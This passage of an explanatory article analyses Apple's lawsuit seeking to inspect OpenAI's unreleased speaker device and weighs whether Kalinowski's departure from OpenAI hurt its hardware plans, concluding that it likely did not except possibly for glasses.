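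Apple wants to inspect the device before it goes on sale. World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware* (2026) summarised Apple's argument that stolen know-how might be impossible to recover once OpenAI has built it into products. An early inspection could help OpenAI if it revealed a problem while the design was still fairly cheap to change.

The suit also takes up the time of the people building the speaker, especially Tan's. It may make suppliers nervous too, because companies that depend on Apple's orders have little reason to annoy Apple for a newcomer. The lawsuit could delay the launch or force design changes, but it probably won't stop the product.

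### Did losing her hurt the devices?

Kalinowski had relevant experience for this product. The speaker reportedly combines a camera, a battery and electronics in a small case, as her headsets did, and she had redesigned almost all of the Quest so that its successor could sell for $100 less. Its moving parts need small motors, and her robotics group was already working with motors. OpenAI's January search for American manufacturers covered both robots and consumer devices, so the two groups may have shared suppliers. The device team could have lost a useful colleague when she left, even if she never managed any of its work.

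But OpenAI had plenty of other people with this kind of experience. Tan had led product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch, which sell far more units than any VR headset. Apple's lawyer told the court that OpenAI didn't have "400 bad apples", only a few, which suggests that roughly 400 former Apple employees work there. OpenAI also decided not to replace Kalinowski, which suggests that the speaker didn't depend on her.

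The evidence clearly suggests that her exit made no real difference to the speaker. OpenAI had set the 2027 date before she left, other people were in charge, and no later report attributes a problem to her absence. The February court filing is much stronger evidence than the lack of such reports, which is weak evidence because OpenAI keeps its device work secret.

If Kalinowski's exit affects any of OpenAI's consumer devices, it will most likely be the glasses, because few people have her experience with AR hardware. But The Information reported only that OpenAI was considering glasses, and they might not have a display. Glasses with just a camera and speakers, like the Ray-Ban Meta, would need much less of what she learned on Orion.
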